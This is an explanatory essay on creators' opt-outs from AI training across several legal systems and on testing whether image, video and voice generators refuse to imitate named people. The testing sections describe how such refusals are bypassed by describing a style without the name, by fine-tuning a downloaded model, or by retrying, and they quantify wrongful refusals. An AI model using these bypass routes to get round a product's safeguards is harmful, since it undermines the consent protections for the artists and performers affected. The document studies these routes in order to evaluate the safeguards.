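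Scholars also disagree about whether stronger rights would help creators. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) urged the judges to be cautious, partly because a rash decision could push Europe towards licensing deals with foreign companies without settling whether creators consent or how much of the money reaches them. A publisher that wins the right to refuse may use it to sell a licence its freelancers never approved.

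### The heron in an EU court

Suppose the illustrator lives in Germany, and the developer copied her heron illustration there, using a link from CCBot's March crawl, a year after she blocked that crawler.

Each download is a separate act of copying, and the Hamburg appeal court judged LAION's download by the circumstances on the day it happened. The developer's download came after her refusal, so the March crawl does not excuse it. But she refused only CCBot, and the developer could use the Amsterdam ruling to argue that a rule addressed to one crawler does not reserve her rights against anyone else.

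She would have a better case if she had also refused the use itself, regardless of who is visiting. A TDMRep file does this, and so does the shared training token, although a developer who downloaded the heron before companies started to read the token could argue that their software did not recognize it. She can also add a sentence to her terms that expressly reserves text and data mining, including AI training. The notice must also cover any separate address from which her host serves the pictures.

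The fan's copy is a harder case. Article 4(3) refers to reserving the use of works, which suggests that one refusal could cover every copy. But a program that reads the fan's board would find no sign of her refusal, so a court that wants reservations to work automatically may not count that refusal. None of the rulings above settles this. She could also argue that the developer had no lawful access to a copy that the fan posted without permission, though a popular image board is very different from the obviously illegal sites that the Advocate General had in mind.

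She would have to prove that:

- she made the drawing and still owns the rights
- the developer copied it, and did so in a place where the court can apply EU law
- her reservation was online on the day of the copying, in a form that software of that date could act on

Dated copies of her robots.txt and terms would cover much of the last point, and her server log might include a record of the download. The developer must show that it had lawful access and, if it relies on the research exception, that it qualifies as a research organisation.

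If she wins, she can get damages and an order against further copying. German courts often set the damages at the licence fee she could have charged. For one drawing that may be a few hundred euros, much less than the lawsuit costs, and the loser in Germany pays much of the other side's legal bill. The court is unlikely to order the developer to delete or retrain the model. A lawsuit makes more sense for a collecting society such as GEMA, which can bring many works into one case and spread the cost.

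### Fair use in the United States

American law has no equivalent of Article 4. A developer sued for copying a work without permission usually claims fair use. The court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the developer copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A use that gives the work a new purpose, which courts call transformative, is more likely to qualify as fair use.

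Refusing permission has little effect under the fair use test. In *Campbell v Acuff-Rose* (1994), a rap group had asked for permission to parody the song "Oh, Pretty Woman" and released its parody after the song's owner refused. The Supreme Court remarked that a refusal does not weigh against a use that is otherwise fair.

By contrast, failing to refuse has counted against an author in court. When the writer Blake Field sued Google for showing stored copies of his pages, a federal court in Nevada ruled for Google in 2006, partly because Field knew he could prevent the copies with a NoArchive tag and chose not to. The court treated that choice as an implied licence. In the United States, staying silent can therefore hurt a creator's case, even where objecting would not help it.

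Three rulings of 2025 applied the test to AI training.

| Case | Where the material came from | Result | Part that a refusal played |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v Ross* (February) | Summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal database | Not fair use | Thomson Reuters had refused a licence, but the judge did not rely on this |
| *Bartz v Anthropic* (June) | Printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned, and books from pirate libraries | Training fair; building a permanent library from pirated copies not fair | None |
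| *Kadrey v Meta* (June) | Books from pirate libraries | Fair, on the evidence before the judge | None |

*Ross* comes closest to the illustrator's situation. Ross Intelligence, a start-up building a legal search tool, asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to Westlaw's content. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, so Ross obtained material based on the database from a contractor. Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross on 2,243 of Westlaw's summaries, mainly because its tool served a similar purpose to Westlaw and competed with it. He also cited harm to a possible market for AI training data. Ross's tool did not generate text, so the ruling may not carry over to a chatbot or an image generator.

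Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware and nearby states. The appeal is about whether the summaries are original enough for copyright and whether the use was fair, not about the refusal.

In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup called training "exceedingly transformative" and compared it to people learning from books. The authors had no chance to refuse, because Anthropic got its copies from print books and pirates, not from the authors' websites. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors but wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. He thought the best argument against such training was that models flood the market with competing works, but the authors had presented almost no evidence of this.

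Refusals could matter more to future cases through the market factor. If creators can refuse and sell licences, they can argue that a developer that takes the work for free deprives them of a sale. Alsup and Chhabria rejected this argument, and Chhabria called it circular because a creator is owed a fee only if the law already requires permission. Bibas accepted a version of it. The growing number of licensing deals makes the lost sales easier to demonstrate, but it does not resolve Chhabria's objection.

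### What the Anthropic settlement paid for

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated copies and agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. The judge gave preliminary approval in September 2025. The settlement covers about 482,000 books. Authors and publishers share roughly $3,000 per book, before legal fees. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files.

The settlement money does not compensate anyone for an ignored refusal. A book qualified if Anthropic had downloaded it from one of two pirate libraries, it had a standard book or retail number, and its owner had registered the copyright in time. The settlement covers past copying, does not license future training, and does not require Anthropic to retrain its models.

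The settlement is itself opt-out, as American class actions for damages usually are. Authors on the list who did nothing stayed in the deal and would give up their claims over those downloads. They were given notice and a deadline, which is more than most creators get before a developer trains on their work.

The illustrator would receive nothing, because a drawing on a website is not a book in a pirate library. If she illustrated a listed book, any share would depend on who held the registered rights and on the terms of her contract.

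### Robots.txt as an access control

Publishers have looked for a claim that does not depend on fair use. Section 1201 of the US copyright act prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work, and some courts have held that fair use is no defence. A measure qualifies if, in normal operation, it requires a visitor to use information or a process authorised by the owner to get to the work. The standard example of circumvention is breaking the encryption on a film.

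Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag and IGN, claimed that OpenAI violated this section by ignoring the robots.txt files on its sites. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees a group of copyright cases against OpenAI in New York, dismissed the claim. He compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which does not control access to the lawn because anyone can walk past it.

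In the EU, robots.txt can be a valid reservation of rights because software can read it, but in the US, a notice that crawlers can read and ignore is not enough under section 1201.

A password, a paywall or a server block looks more like a lock. A login clearly requires information from the owner, but a block that only checks the user agent is easier to challenge, because crawlers can fake the user agent. If the illustrator proved circumvention, she could claim $200 to $2,500 for each act, so the amount would depend more on the number of acts than on the value of the drawing.

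Her site's terms of use are another possible basis for a claim, but a weak one. A developer can deny that it ever agreed to them. In 2024, a federal court in California also rejected some of X's claims against the scraping company Bright Data because a website cannot use its terms to create a private version of copyright law.

### The heron in an American court

The illustrator's robots.txt rules are optional in the United States, but registering the drawing with the Copyright Office matters a great deal. The owner of an American work must register it before suing. Creators of most foreign works can sue without registering, but they too lose statutory damages, the most valuable remedy, if they register too late. Registration must usually come before the infringement begins or within three months of publication. A court can award statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000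 if the infringement was wilful, without proof of what the creator lost.

She must prove that she owns the copyright in the heron picture and that the developer copied it. The developer must then justify the copying as fair use. Under Chhabria's reasoning, she should collect evidence that generated bird pictures are replacing hers, such as lost commissions, falling prices, and clients who told her they had switched. An artist who sells to field guide publishers might show this more convincingly than a novelist could show that chatbots hurt sales of one book.

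Her refusal could still help with damages. If the court finds that the training was not fair use, a dated rule against the developer's crawler is some evidence that the developer knew she objected, which supports a finding of wilful infringement. That argument is stronger if the developer's own crawler copied the heron picture than if the developer found it in somebody else's dataset and never read her file.

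A full lawsuit costs far more than most illustrators earn in a year. Creators can instead bring a claim without a lawyer to the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims body within the Copyright Office that can award up to $30,000 per case. But the respondent can opt out, and a developer relying on a fair use defence would have good reason to. A class action is more realistic, but classes often include only registered works.

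### Britain after the 2026 report

British law allows copying for data analysis only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a broader exception with an opt-out as its preferred option. Among respondents to its online questionnaire, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in all cases and 3% supported the government's option. In its March 2026 report, the government said it no longer had a preferred option, and it did not propose a new exception, so the existing law remains.

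That seems better for the illustrator than the EU's rule, since she doesn't have to refuse in any particular form. But she would have difficulty showing that the copying took place in Britain. Getty Images, a picture agency with far more resources, sued Stability AI in London over millions of photographs and dropped its main training claim during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

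Getty also argued that distributing the finished model in Britain was unlawful. In November 2025 the High Court disagreed, because the model did not store copies of the photographs. A week later the Munich court took the opposite view of memorised lyrics, though it had evidence that the model in that case could reproduce them. Getty received permission to appeal the High Court's decision.

If the illustrator could prove copying in Britain, she could use the small claims track of the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court, which handles claims of up to £10,000 and limits the costs a losing party must pay. Unlike in the United States, the developer could not opt out of the proceedings. She could win damages, normally close to a reasonable licence fee.

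British publishers obtained a more immediate result through competition law. According to Fortune (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority's June 2026 order, which led to Google's switch for AI search, also requires Google to give publishers "effective tools" to keep their content out of its other generative AI services, and to cite that content properly. Google must respect a publisher's refusal under the order without anyone having to prove infringement. But the order applies only to Google and rests on its power over search, so it does not give the illustrator a claim against a developer of image generators.

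### Australia's proposal

Australian copyright law has no general exception for data mining and no open-ended fair use defence. It permits copying for listed purposes, such as research, criticism and news reporting. The government ruled out a data mining exception in October 2025, but an opt-out was under consideration again in 2026. The Creators' Rights Alliance opposed that proposal in its letter.

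Today an Australian illustrator who can show that a developer copied her heron illustration in Australia has a claim even if her site had no robots.txt. Under an opt-out system, she would also have to show that she had refused in the right form before the copying. She would then bear the risk that her host doesn't offer a setting, that a platform strips her metadata, or that a court rejects her wording, as happened to Kneschke.

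An opt-out could still leave some creators better off in practice if it came with protections that current law lacks, such as mandatory disclosure of training sources and a regulator that checks compliance. Creators can seldom enforce their current right to be asked first, because most large models come from companies that train abroad, where Australian copyright law has little reach. A condition on selling models in Australia, similar to the AI Act's, could apply wherever the training happened. Without such a condition, an opt-out would be no easier to enforce than the right it replaced.

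## Testing whether a model refuses to imitate a named person

The legal claims above concern copying for training, but the illustrator may lose more work to clients who type her name into an image generator instead of hiring her. A refusal to imitate her is meant to block those requests. It is easier to check than a promise about training data, because anyone with an account can test it by typing her name.

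### Where a product can refuse

Suppose a user asks for a picture of a heron at dawn in the illustrator's style, giving her name. The developer can intervene before the request reaches the model, while the model responds, or after it has made the picture. The developer can also prepare the training data so that the model does not learn to associate her name with her work. Tools that clone voices or faces can also verify the user's identity.

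| Where the developer intervenes | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names from training captions | Requests that rely on the name | Descriptions of the style, uploaded examples |
| Filtering the request | Names on the developer's list | Names not on the list, descriptions |
| Rewriting the request | Names, without turning the user away | Any style that the new wording still describes |
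| Training the model to decline | Phrasings that no list anticipated | Some requests, unpredictably |
| Checking the finished output | Lookalikes, however the user asked for them | People whose work or face the checker doesn't know |
| Verifying identity before cloning | Attempts to clone a stranger | Faked proof of consent |

Removing names from captions works because an image model learns which words go with which visual features. If no caption contains the illustrator's name, typing it should change little, though her pictures still shape the model. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) found that adding an artist's name often had little or no effect on pictures from two recent models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev. The developers may have removed the names deliberately, or used captioning software that rarely names the artist. A user who types the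 illustrator's name and gets an ordinary heron therefore can't tell whether the developer meant to protect her.

Filtering requests is simpler, but *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) points out that users can also evoke an artist's style by describing brushstrokes and textures. Rewriting requests has the same weakness, because an accurate description of the illustrator's style may give the user most of what he wanted.

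Only a check on the output could catch a lookalike that someone requested by description, and the checker has to be able to recognise what is being imitated. It might easily recognise a film star, but the illustrator's herons resemble those of many other bird artists.

Developers therefore combine several checks. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports a test with requests designed to produce forbidden pictures. The model made 685 such pictures. The check on requests would have caught 77.2% of them, the check on pictures 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%. If the two checks failed independently, both would have missed about 2.9% (22.8% × 12.7%). They missed 3.9%, so they tend somewhat to miss the same pictures. The test covered OpenAI's general safety categories, and an artist's style is probably harder to recognise than nudity or blood.

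Extra checks also block more legitimate requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) compared filters alone with filters plus a chat model trained to refuse. On difficult requests written by outside testers, adding the chat model reduced forbidden results from 4.5% to 2.9%, but refusals of requests that OpenAI's rules allowed rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. On requests that resembled ordinary use, these wrongful refusals were much rarer, at 0.4% with filters alone and 0.7% with both.

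### What a refusal leaves in the model

Refusing to imitate an illustrator does not undo a model's training on that illustrator's work. OpenAI trained DALL·E 3, its 2023 image generator, on a mix of publicly available and licensed pictures (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator, it said that training on a vast variety of styles let the generator create and transform images convincingly. The generator still declined some requests that drew on that ability.

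The model can therefore still use what it learned from the heron when nobody mentions the illustrator. The developer can also withdraw a refusal without retraining anything, as OpenAI did with public figures. It had tried to block all pictures of them in its DALL·E models, but in March 2025 it allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out.

Filters are usually part of the product, not the model, so people who download a model don't get them. They can also fine-tune the model on a small set of one artist's pictures. *StyleProtect* (2025) warns that this produces high-quality counterfeits of a style. Someone who does this on his own computer with the illustrator's 500 pictures never has to type her name to imitate her style.

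A model's refusal to imitate an artist does nothing for her if she objects to training on her work, but if she mainly fears losing commissions, it may help her more than winning a lawsuit over one drawing.

### Stable Diffusion 2, DALL·E 3 and the Ghibli pictures

In November 2022, Stability AI accidentally set off the first large dispute over artists' names when it released Stable Diffusion 2. Users complained that names such as Greg Rutkowski's no longer gave them the style they expected. Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator, had been among the most requested artists in the earlier version and had objected to this. Emad Mostaque, Stability's chief executive at the time, said the company had not removed particular artists. It had replaced the text encoder, the part that turns words into numbers the model can use, and the new encoder had learned different associations with names. In 2023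 a user fine-tuned an add-on that brought Rutkowski's style back.

DALL·E 3 declined requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, and in 2025 OpenAI applied the same rule to GPT-4o, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*. OpenAI described this as a conservative approach while it learned how creative people used the tool. The rule does not cover dead artists, even if their heirs object.

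OpenAI's block on artists' names also left out studios. GPT-4o's image generator launched on 25 March 2025, and users immediately began turning their photographs into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company that made *Spirited Away*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did the same with his profile picture. OpenAI had not banned the style, contrary to eWeek's headline. According to The Decoder, OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT still blocked artists' names but allowed studio styles for creative fan work. The Decoder also found that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests for Ghibli.

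The distinction between naming an artist and naming a studio is hard to defend for Studio Ghibli. Hayao Miyazaki, its co-founder and best-known director, was alive, and many people associate its style with him. OpenAI forbade requests that named Miyazaki but allowed requests for much the same thing that named his studio. An individual illustrator doesn't have this gap in her protection because she has no studio name that users could substitute for hers, but an artist who works under a brand name might have it.

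### Sora 2 and consent for faces

Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, came out with a social app on 30 September 2025 and had a stricter rule for living people. It was supposed to refuse to make videos of anyone who hadn't agreed. According to iAfrica, users scanned their own faces to make videos of themselves and could let other people use the scans. OpenAI called these scans "cameos" but renamed them "characters" after the company Cameo won a legal challenge.

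It didn't always do so. During the invitation-only launch, users generated the voice and likeness of *Breaking Bad* actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. He told the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* quotes him as worried for all performers. In a joint statement on 20 October, SAG-AFTRA (2025), Cranston, OpenAI and the talent agencies confirmed that OpenAI had required opt-in from the start. OpenAI expressed regret for what it called unintentional generations and strengthened its safeguards.

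Cranston never scanned his face for other users to use, so Sora must have drawn on what its model had already learned about him, or on material that users supplied. An opt-in rule for faces therefore depends on the same filters as an opt-out rule, and if the filters miss a name, a person who never agreed still appears.

The opt-in rule protected living actors by default but did not cover historical figures. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and his daughter Bernice King complained that they used his image in a demeaning way, according to Fortune (2025). On 16 October OpenAI paused videos of him. It acknowledged strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. Valinsky reports in *OpenAI’s Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. Deepfakes After His Family Complained* that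 authorised representatives or estates could ask OpenAI to leave a person out. A dead actor's protection therefore depended on relatives noticing the videos and contacting OpenAI.

OpenAI changed its approach to fictional characters too. At launch, the characters' owners had to opt out, but within days Altman promised them something closer to opt-in control. NPR (2025) reported that by 20 October the company had said it would block well-known characters on Sora's public feed and take down existing videos that broke its rules.

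On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the closure to a narrower focus and a shortage of computing power, not to the disputes over consent. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the last day for developers who used the model in their own software. OpenAI also planned to delete users' Sora data after any final export period. A performer's choices about the use of her face in Sora therefore don't protect her in another company's video generator, where she has to make them again.

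### The written rules compared

Written rules differ most between kinds of product. The table gives the date of each rule because companies change their rules often and with little notice.

| Product | Living artists | Dead artists | Studios and characters | Voices and faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT images, March 2025 | Refuses their styles | No restriction stated | Allows studio styles | Allows adult public figures unless they opt out |
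| Sora, October 2025 (closed 2026) | Must opt in to appear; no style rule stated | Estates can opt out of likenesses | Blocks well-known characters on the public feed | Living people must opt in |
| Adobe Stock, June 2026 | Bans their names in prompts | Same ban | Bans characters and franchises | Bans known people |
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, March 2025 | No style rule examined | No style rule examined | No style rule examined | User ticks a box claiming the right to clone a voice |
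| Suno and Udio (songs), 2024 | Suno rejected names; Udio replaced them | Same treatment | No rule examined | Covered only through names |
| OpenAI's text models, October 2025 | No rule on style among those for creators | Same | Same | Not applicable to text |

Neither OpenAI's April 2026 document for ChatGPT Images 2.0 nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, mentions living artists, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has dropped its rule about them for pictures or kept it without repeating it. A test would settle the question faster than reading more documents.

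Adobe Stock, a marketplace for pictures, has the broadest ban. With some exceptions, Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* tells contributors of AI-generated content not to use artists' names, or phrases such as "in the style of", in prompts, titles or keywords. The policy restricts what people may sell there rather than what a generator will make. Adobe can check the keywords, but it probably has to trust contributors about their prompts.

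For songs, names also matter more than sounds. Under Suno's November 2025 agreement with Warner Music, Warner's artists can decide whether the service may use their names, voices and likenesses. Musicians outside such deals still depend on the filter.

Text products restrict imitation least. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, has a section headed "Respect creators and their rights". The section gives two examples, refusing to print a song's full lyrics and refusing to get around a newspaper's paywall. Neither concerns style, and the section states no rule that a novelist could cite if she wanted ChatGPT to refuse pastiches of her work.

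### Refusals measured on image generators

*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test. Most of the team works for Sony AI, part of a group that owns films, games and music, so their employer benefits from strong filters. In March 2026 the team tested 14 image generators on 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos, writing nine requests for each. Three requests gave the name, and six only described the appearance.

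The three models that the researchers downloaded and ran themselves refused no requests. Among the 11 commercial models, refusal rates ranged from about 1% for Stability AI's models to about 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2. The strictest models relied heavily on names. Two from Amazon and one from Runway refused about 80% of requests that gave a name. Nearly all the named requests they accepted were for logos, so they refused almost every request for a named person or character.

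On average, the models refused only 7% to 8% of requests that described a subject without naming it, and 27% to 28% of those requests produced a picture that the researchers' software recognised as a protected person, character or logo.

Hoag and colleagues used another AI model to judge the pictures, and this is the weak part of the study. The model was right on 67.7% of a separate set of 14,809 labelled images. It tended to flag protected material where there was none, so the rates of successful imitation are probably too high. The refusal rates don't have this problem, because the researchers took them from the services' error messages. But those messages don't show whether a service refused because of the name or because of something else in the request.

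A low rate of imitation can also have causes other than refusal. The models refused only 7 of 56 sample requests for the actor Daniel Craig, but the software recognised him in just 19 of the results. For the superhero Wonder Woman, they refused 15 of 56 and produced a recognisable picture for 40. Models often draw real faces badly. They also produced recognisable results about 1.7 times as often for better-known subjects as for lesser-known ones. The illustrator may therefore be protected partly because she is not well known, and she would lose that protection as her work became popular.

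The test did not cover artists' styles, where judging resemblance is harder.

### Imitating a writer's voice

The best measurements of style imitation come from studies of prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitated 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did the same task using 20 sample passages and a description of each author's style. Readers compared a human imitation with an AI one without knowing which was which.

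When the AI was given only instructions, the trained writers strongly preferred the human imitations. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), puts this preference at 82.7%. The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on each. After fine-tuning, expert readers judged the AI version closer to the author's style about 74% of the time, and ordinary readers about 80%. The median cost was $81 per author. The AI text overlapped little with the originals, so the models had not copied passages.

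The passages were short, and the human competitors were also imitating the authors, so the study does not show that readers prefer AI to the authors themselves. The procedure matters as much as the scores for understanding refusals, because all three chatbots imitated every author named. Each fine-tuning example for GPT-4o also asked for a passage in the style of a named living writer, and OpenAI's service accepted the examples. A check on uploaded training examples could have caught those names, but a user could avoid it by leaving the names out.

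### Cloning a voice with a ticked box

For *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tried in March 2025 to clone a voice with six products, using existing recordings of one of its own employees. Voice products can require proof of consent before cloning a voice, but ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked the tester to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone it (IT Brew, 2025). None of the four had a technical way to make sure the speaker had agreed (Axios, *AI voice-cloning scams*, 2025).

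Descript went further by requiring users to record themselves reading a statement of consent, though Consumer Reports found that this too was easy to get around. Resemble AI, the sixth product, also had somewhat better safeguards. Consumer Reports later told a US Senate subcommittee that many of the services lacked basic precautions, such as using a spoken consent script and collecting customers' identifying details.

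Six products are too few to give a rate for the industry, and the companies may have changed their checks since. But the test does show a weakness to look for, which is consent recorded by a ticked box. The box records a promise by the person who wants the clone, and the person whose voice it is never hears about it. An actor is in a worse position than the illustrator, since a few public interviews may supply all the audio a cloning tool needs.

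### A test with 300 requests

Suppose an association of illustrators wants to test PlumePaint, a fictional image generator whose developer promises to refuse imitations of anyone who objects and allow imitations of anyone who agrees. The association can run the test in a week.

1. Recruit 100 illustrators who have refused imitation and 100 who have agreed to it, and register their choices with the developer. Ask all 200 for permission to run the test, since it may produce imitations of people who object to them.
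2. Write one request naming each person, with the same wording and similar subjects in both groups. Then write 100 requests that describe the styles of the people who refused, without their names.
3. Fix the scoring rules before starting. Record the date, the version of the product, and whether the testers use the app or the interface for developers.
4. Send each request once in a new conversation, in random order. Send it again if the service is overloaded, and don't count that as a refusal.
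5. Ask three people who know the illustrators' work to judge each picture without seeing the request. Mix in 100 pictures that PlumePaint made from neutral requests, to learn how often the judges see a resemblance by chance.
6. Keep the pictures private and delete them after the analysis.

Using 100 different people matters because, if the association sent ten requests for each of ten illustrators, one name missing from PlumePaint's list would cause ten failures, and the results would look more certain than they were.

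Invented results might look like this:

| Requests | Refused | Picture without a clear resemblance | Recognisable imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 naming people who refused | 92 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 naming people who agreed | 11 | 20 | 69 |
| 100 describing the people who refused | 7 | 55 | 38 |

PlumePaint's refusal rate for people who objected is 92 ÷ 100, or 92%. Its wrongful refusal rate, for people who agreed, is 11 ÷ 100, or 11%. The second rate is needed because a product that refused everything would score 100% on the first.

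Another 100 requests would give slightly different numbers, so the association should report a 95% interval. The Wilson method works well for proportions near 0% or 100%. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of requests and *z* = 1.96:

centre = (*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

For 92 refusals out of 100, the interval is about 85% to 96%, with a centre of 90.4% and a half-width of 5.4 points. The interval for wrongful refusals is about 6% to 19%. A claim by PlumePaint's developer to stop 99% of such requests would be inconsistent with this test, but a claim of 95% would be compatible with it.

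The results for the descriptions are the most worrying. PlumePaint refused only 7 of them and produced 38 recognisable imitations, with an interval of about 29% to 48%. If the judges also saw one of the illustrators' styles in 10 of the 100 neutral pictures, roughly 28 of the 38 imitations would be more than chance resemblance. The developer could then truthfully advertise a 92% refusal rate even though people who don't use names get an imitation more than a quarter of the time.

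The association should also repeat the eight named requests that PlumePaint didn't refuse. If requests naming the same people succeed every time, those names are probably missing from the list and the developer can add them. If the refusals vary at random between attempts, users can raise their chance of success by retrying. With an 8% chance of success on each independent attempt, a user who tried five times would succeed at least once about 34% of the time (1 − 0.92⁵).

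A small change between two tests could easily be due to chance. If PlumePaint had refused 85 of 100 named requests in March and 92 in December, the seven-point rise would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. Halving that margin takes about four times as many requests.

The same design works for a voice tool, with two changes. Testers should use recordings of volunteers, as Consumer Reports did, because cloning tools copy a recording and a description of a voice in words is a much weaker test. They should also count a clone as a failure if the product makes it without checking that the speaker agreed.

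### Style as common property

Many people object to models refusing to imitate a style. Artists have always learned by imitating each other, and nobody owns the idea of drawing herons in ink. Copyright generally doesn't protect style, although Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel's argument that a distinctive combination of choices may deserve protection. If a product refuses a request that a human illustrator could lawfully accept, the developer has in effect given the artist a right that legislators chose not to grant.

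Chakrabarty and colleagues answer that AI systems, unlike human readers, have to copy works first and can then produce competing work in far greater quantity. They suggest letting developers train general models on copyrighted books if the models refuse to imitate individual authors except in parody. That compromise would suit a novelist who fears competition, but not one who doesn't want their books in the training data.

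The objection is weaker against name filters than against checks on the pictures themselves. A name filter removes very little from the common stock because users can still ask for loose ink lines and pale washes, as the tests on descriptions show, though this also makes it poor protection. A check that blocked every picture resembling the illustrator's would remove much more. It would stop other people who had drawn that way for years, and a developer would have to decide whose style it was.

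Parody and study are harder for a filter to allow. A parody works only if the audience recognises its target, and a filter that detects a name can't easily distinguish a parody from an imitation meant to replace the person's own work. An art teacher who wants to compare a living illustrator's line with a student's may be unable to generate an example, though she can still show the real drawings. Joanne Jang of OpenAI writes in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post on her blog Reservoir Samples, that the company's 2025 launch rules aimed to allow as much creative freedom as possible while preventing real harm. She adds that people seldom count the good uses that a refusal prevents.

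For private people and working artists, the drawback of a name refusal seems small compared with what it protects. The illustrator is not a political figure, so few people will want to parody her herons, and those who do can draw their own. The case for refusal is weaker for politicians and historical figures, because their critics need to depict them. An estate that can remove a civil rights leader from a video tool can keep him out of critical films made with it as well as insulting clips, and the person who decides may be an heir with his own views.

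A product that refuses to imitate any living artist also overrides those who consent. An illustrator can't use it to sketch variations in her own style, or let a children's hospital use it to make posters in that style. A product can respect both consent and refusal only if it records individual choices and checks who is making them. Sora did this for faces by scanning them. Nobody can scan a drawing style to find out whose it is, so the developer would need some other proof, which would be open to false claims, as registries are.

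## Enforcing a refusal to be imitated

Someone imitated by a product without her consent usually can't sue the developer just for breaking its own rules. In the United States, her main claim is the right of publicity, the legal right to control the commercial use of one's identity. It comes mostly from state law, so it varies by state. Unlike the EU's rule on training, the right is opt-in, so she can sue even if she never opted out.

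Under California's judge-made version, she has to prove four things:

- the defendant used her identity
- the defendant gained from it, commercially or otherwise
- she had not consented
- the use injured her

New York's version is a statute that prohibits using a living person's name, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade within the state without written consent. An actor whose face appears in an advertisement meets the first requirement, but the illustrator may not, because a heron that looks like one of hers doesn't obviously use her identity.

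### Two singers who had said no

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, planned television commercials built on popular songs of the 1970s. It wanted the original singers and phoned Bette Midler's manager, who turned the job down on learning it was a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backing singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's recording of "Do You Want To Dance". The agency had a licence for the song and didn't use Midler's name or picture. Many of Hedwig's friends who heard the commercial thought the singer was Midler.

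The trial court compared the agency's conduct to a thief's but found no law against it. The federal appeals court for California reversed that decision. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, Judge John Noonan (1988) wrote that copyright doesn't cover a voice. California's publicity statute didn't help Midler either, because it covers the use of a person's own voice and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. But he held that under judge-made law, an advertiser commits a civil wrong if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. He added that not every imitation of a voice in advertising would qualify. Midler later won $400,000, according to the University of Oregon's *J385* course page on communication law.

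Tom Waits had gone further than Midler, telling interviewers for years that musicians should not do commercials. In 1988 Tracy-Locke wrote a radio commercial for Frito-Lay's SalsaRio Doritos that was inspired by Waits's song "Step Right Up", a parody of sales patter. The agency auditioned Stephen Carter, who had spent ten years perfecting an imitation of Waits's gravelly voice. The commercial's musical director warned Carter that he sounded too much like Waits to get the job.

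Carter got the job anyway. The agency's producer had once offered Waits a Diet Coke commercial, and he told Carter that "you never heard anybody say no so fast in your life". As a precaution, the producer also recorded a version with a different singer. A manager then phoned the agency's lawyer but mentioned only that the commercial had the same feeling as Waits's music. Frito-Lay chose Carter's version after the agency promised to cover the company against a lawsuit. More than 250 stations broadcast the commercial, and Waits heard it while appearing on a Los Angeles radio programme.

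The jury's awards, as Judge Robert Boochever (1992), in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc*, itemised them, were:

| Reason for the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Market value of Waits's singing | $100,000 |
| Injury to his feelings | $200,000 |
| Injury to his reputation and future earnings from publicity | $75,000 |
| Punishment of Tracy-Locke | $1,500,000 |
| Punishment of Frito-Lay | $500,000 |
| False endorsement under federal trademark law | $100,000 |

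The appeals court removed the last award because it paid for the singing twice. That left $2.375 million plus legal fees.

Neither singer had to prove a refusal, but in both cases the refusal was useful evidence. Noonan asked why the agency had approached Midler if her voice was worth nothing to it. Waits's refusals also increased his damages, because the jury could conclude that the ad made a public opponent of commercials look like a hypocrite. The agency's knowledge of his policy and of the *Midler* ruling supported the punitive award. A performer who objects to AI clones therefore has good reason to say so publicly and keep dated proof, such as an interview or a registry entry. In American copyright law, however, a refusal carries little weight when a court considers fair use.

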